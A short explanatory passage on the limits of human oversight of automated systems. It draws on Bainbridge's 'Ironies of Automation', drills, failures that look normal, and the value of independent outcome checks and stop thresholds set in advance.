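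Lisanne Bainbridge reportedly described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them. Regular drills are the usual remedy, and nuclear plants spend heavily on them. An AI company may find it harder to keep drills current, because a software update can change how the system fails long before the next drill.

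Failures that look normal are harder to respond to. Remote staff who step in only when a car sends a help request may never learn about an error that the car's software doesn't detect. OpenAI's responders received an alert and still thought they could leave the activity running. An organisation can reduce this risk by checking outcomes through a separate source, such as customer reports or measurements taken outside the system, and by deciding in advance which readings require a stop. Without such a source, adding staff helps little because they wouldn't know that they needed to act.
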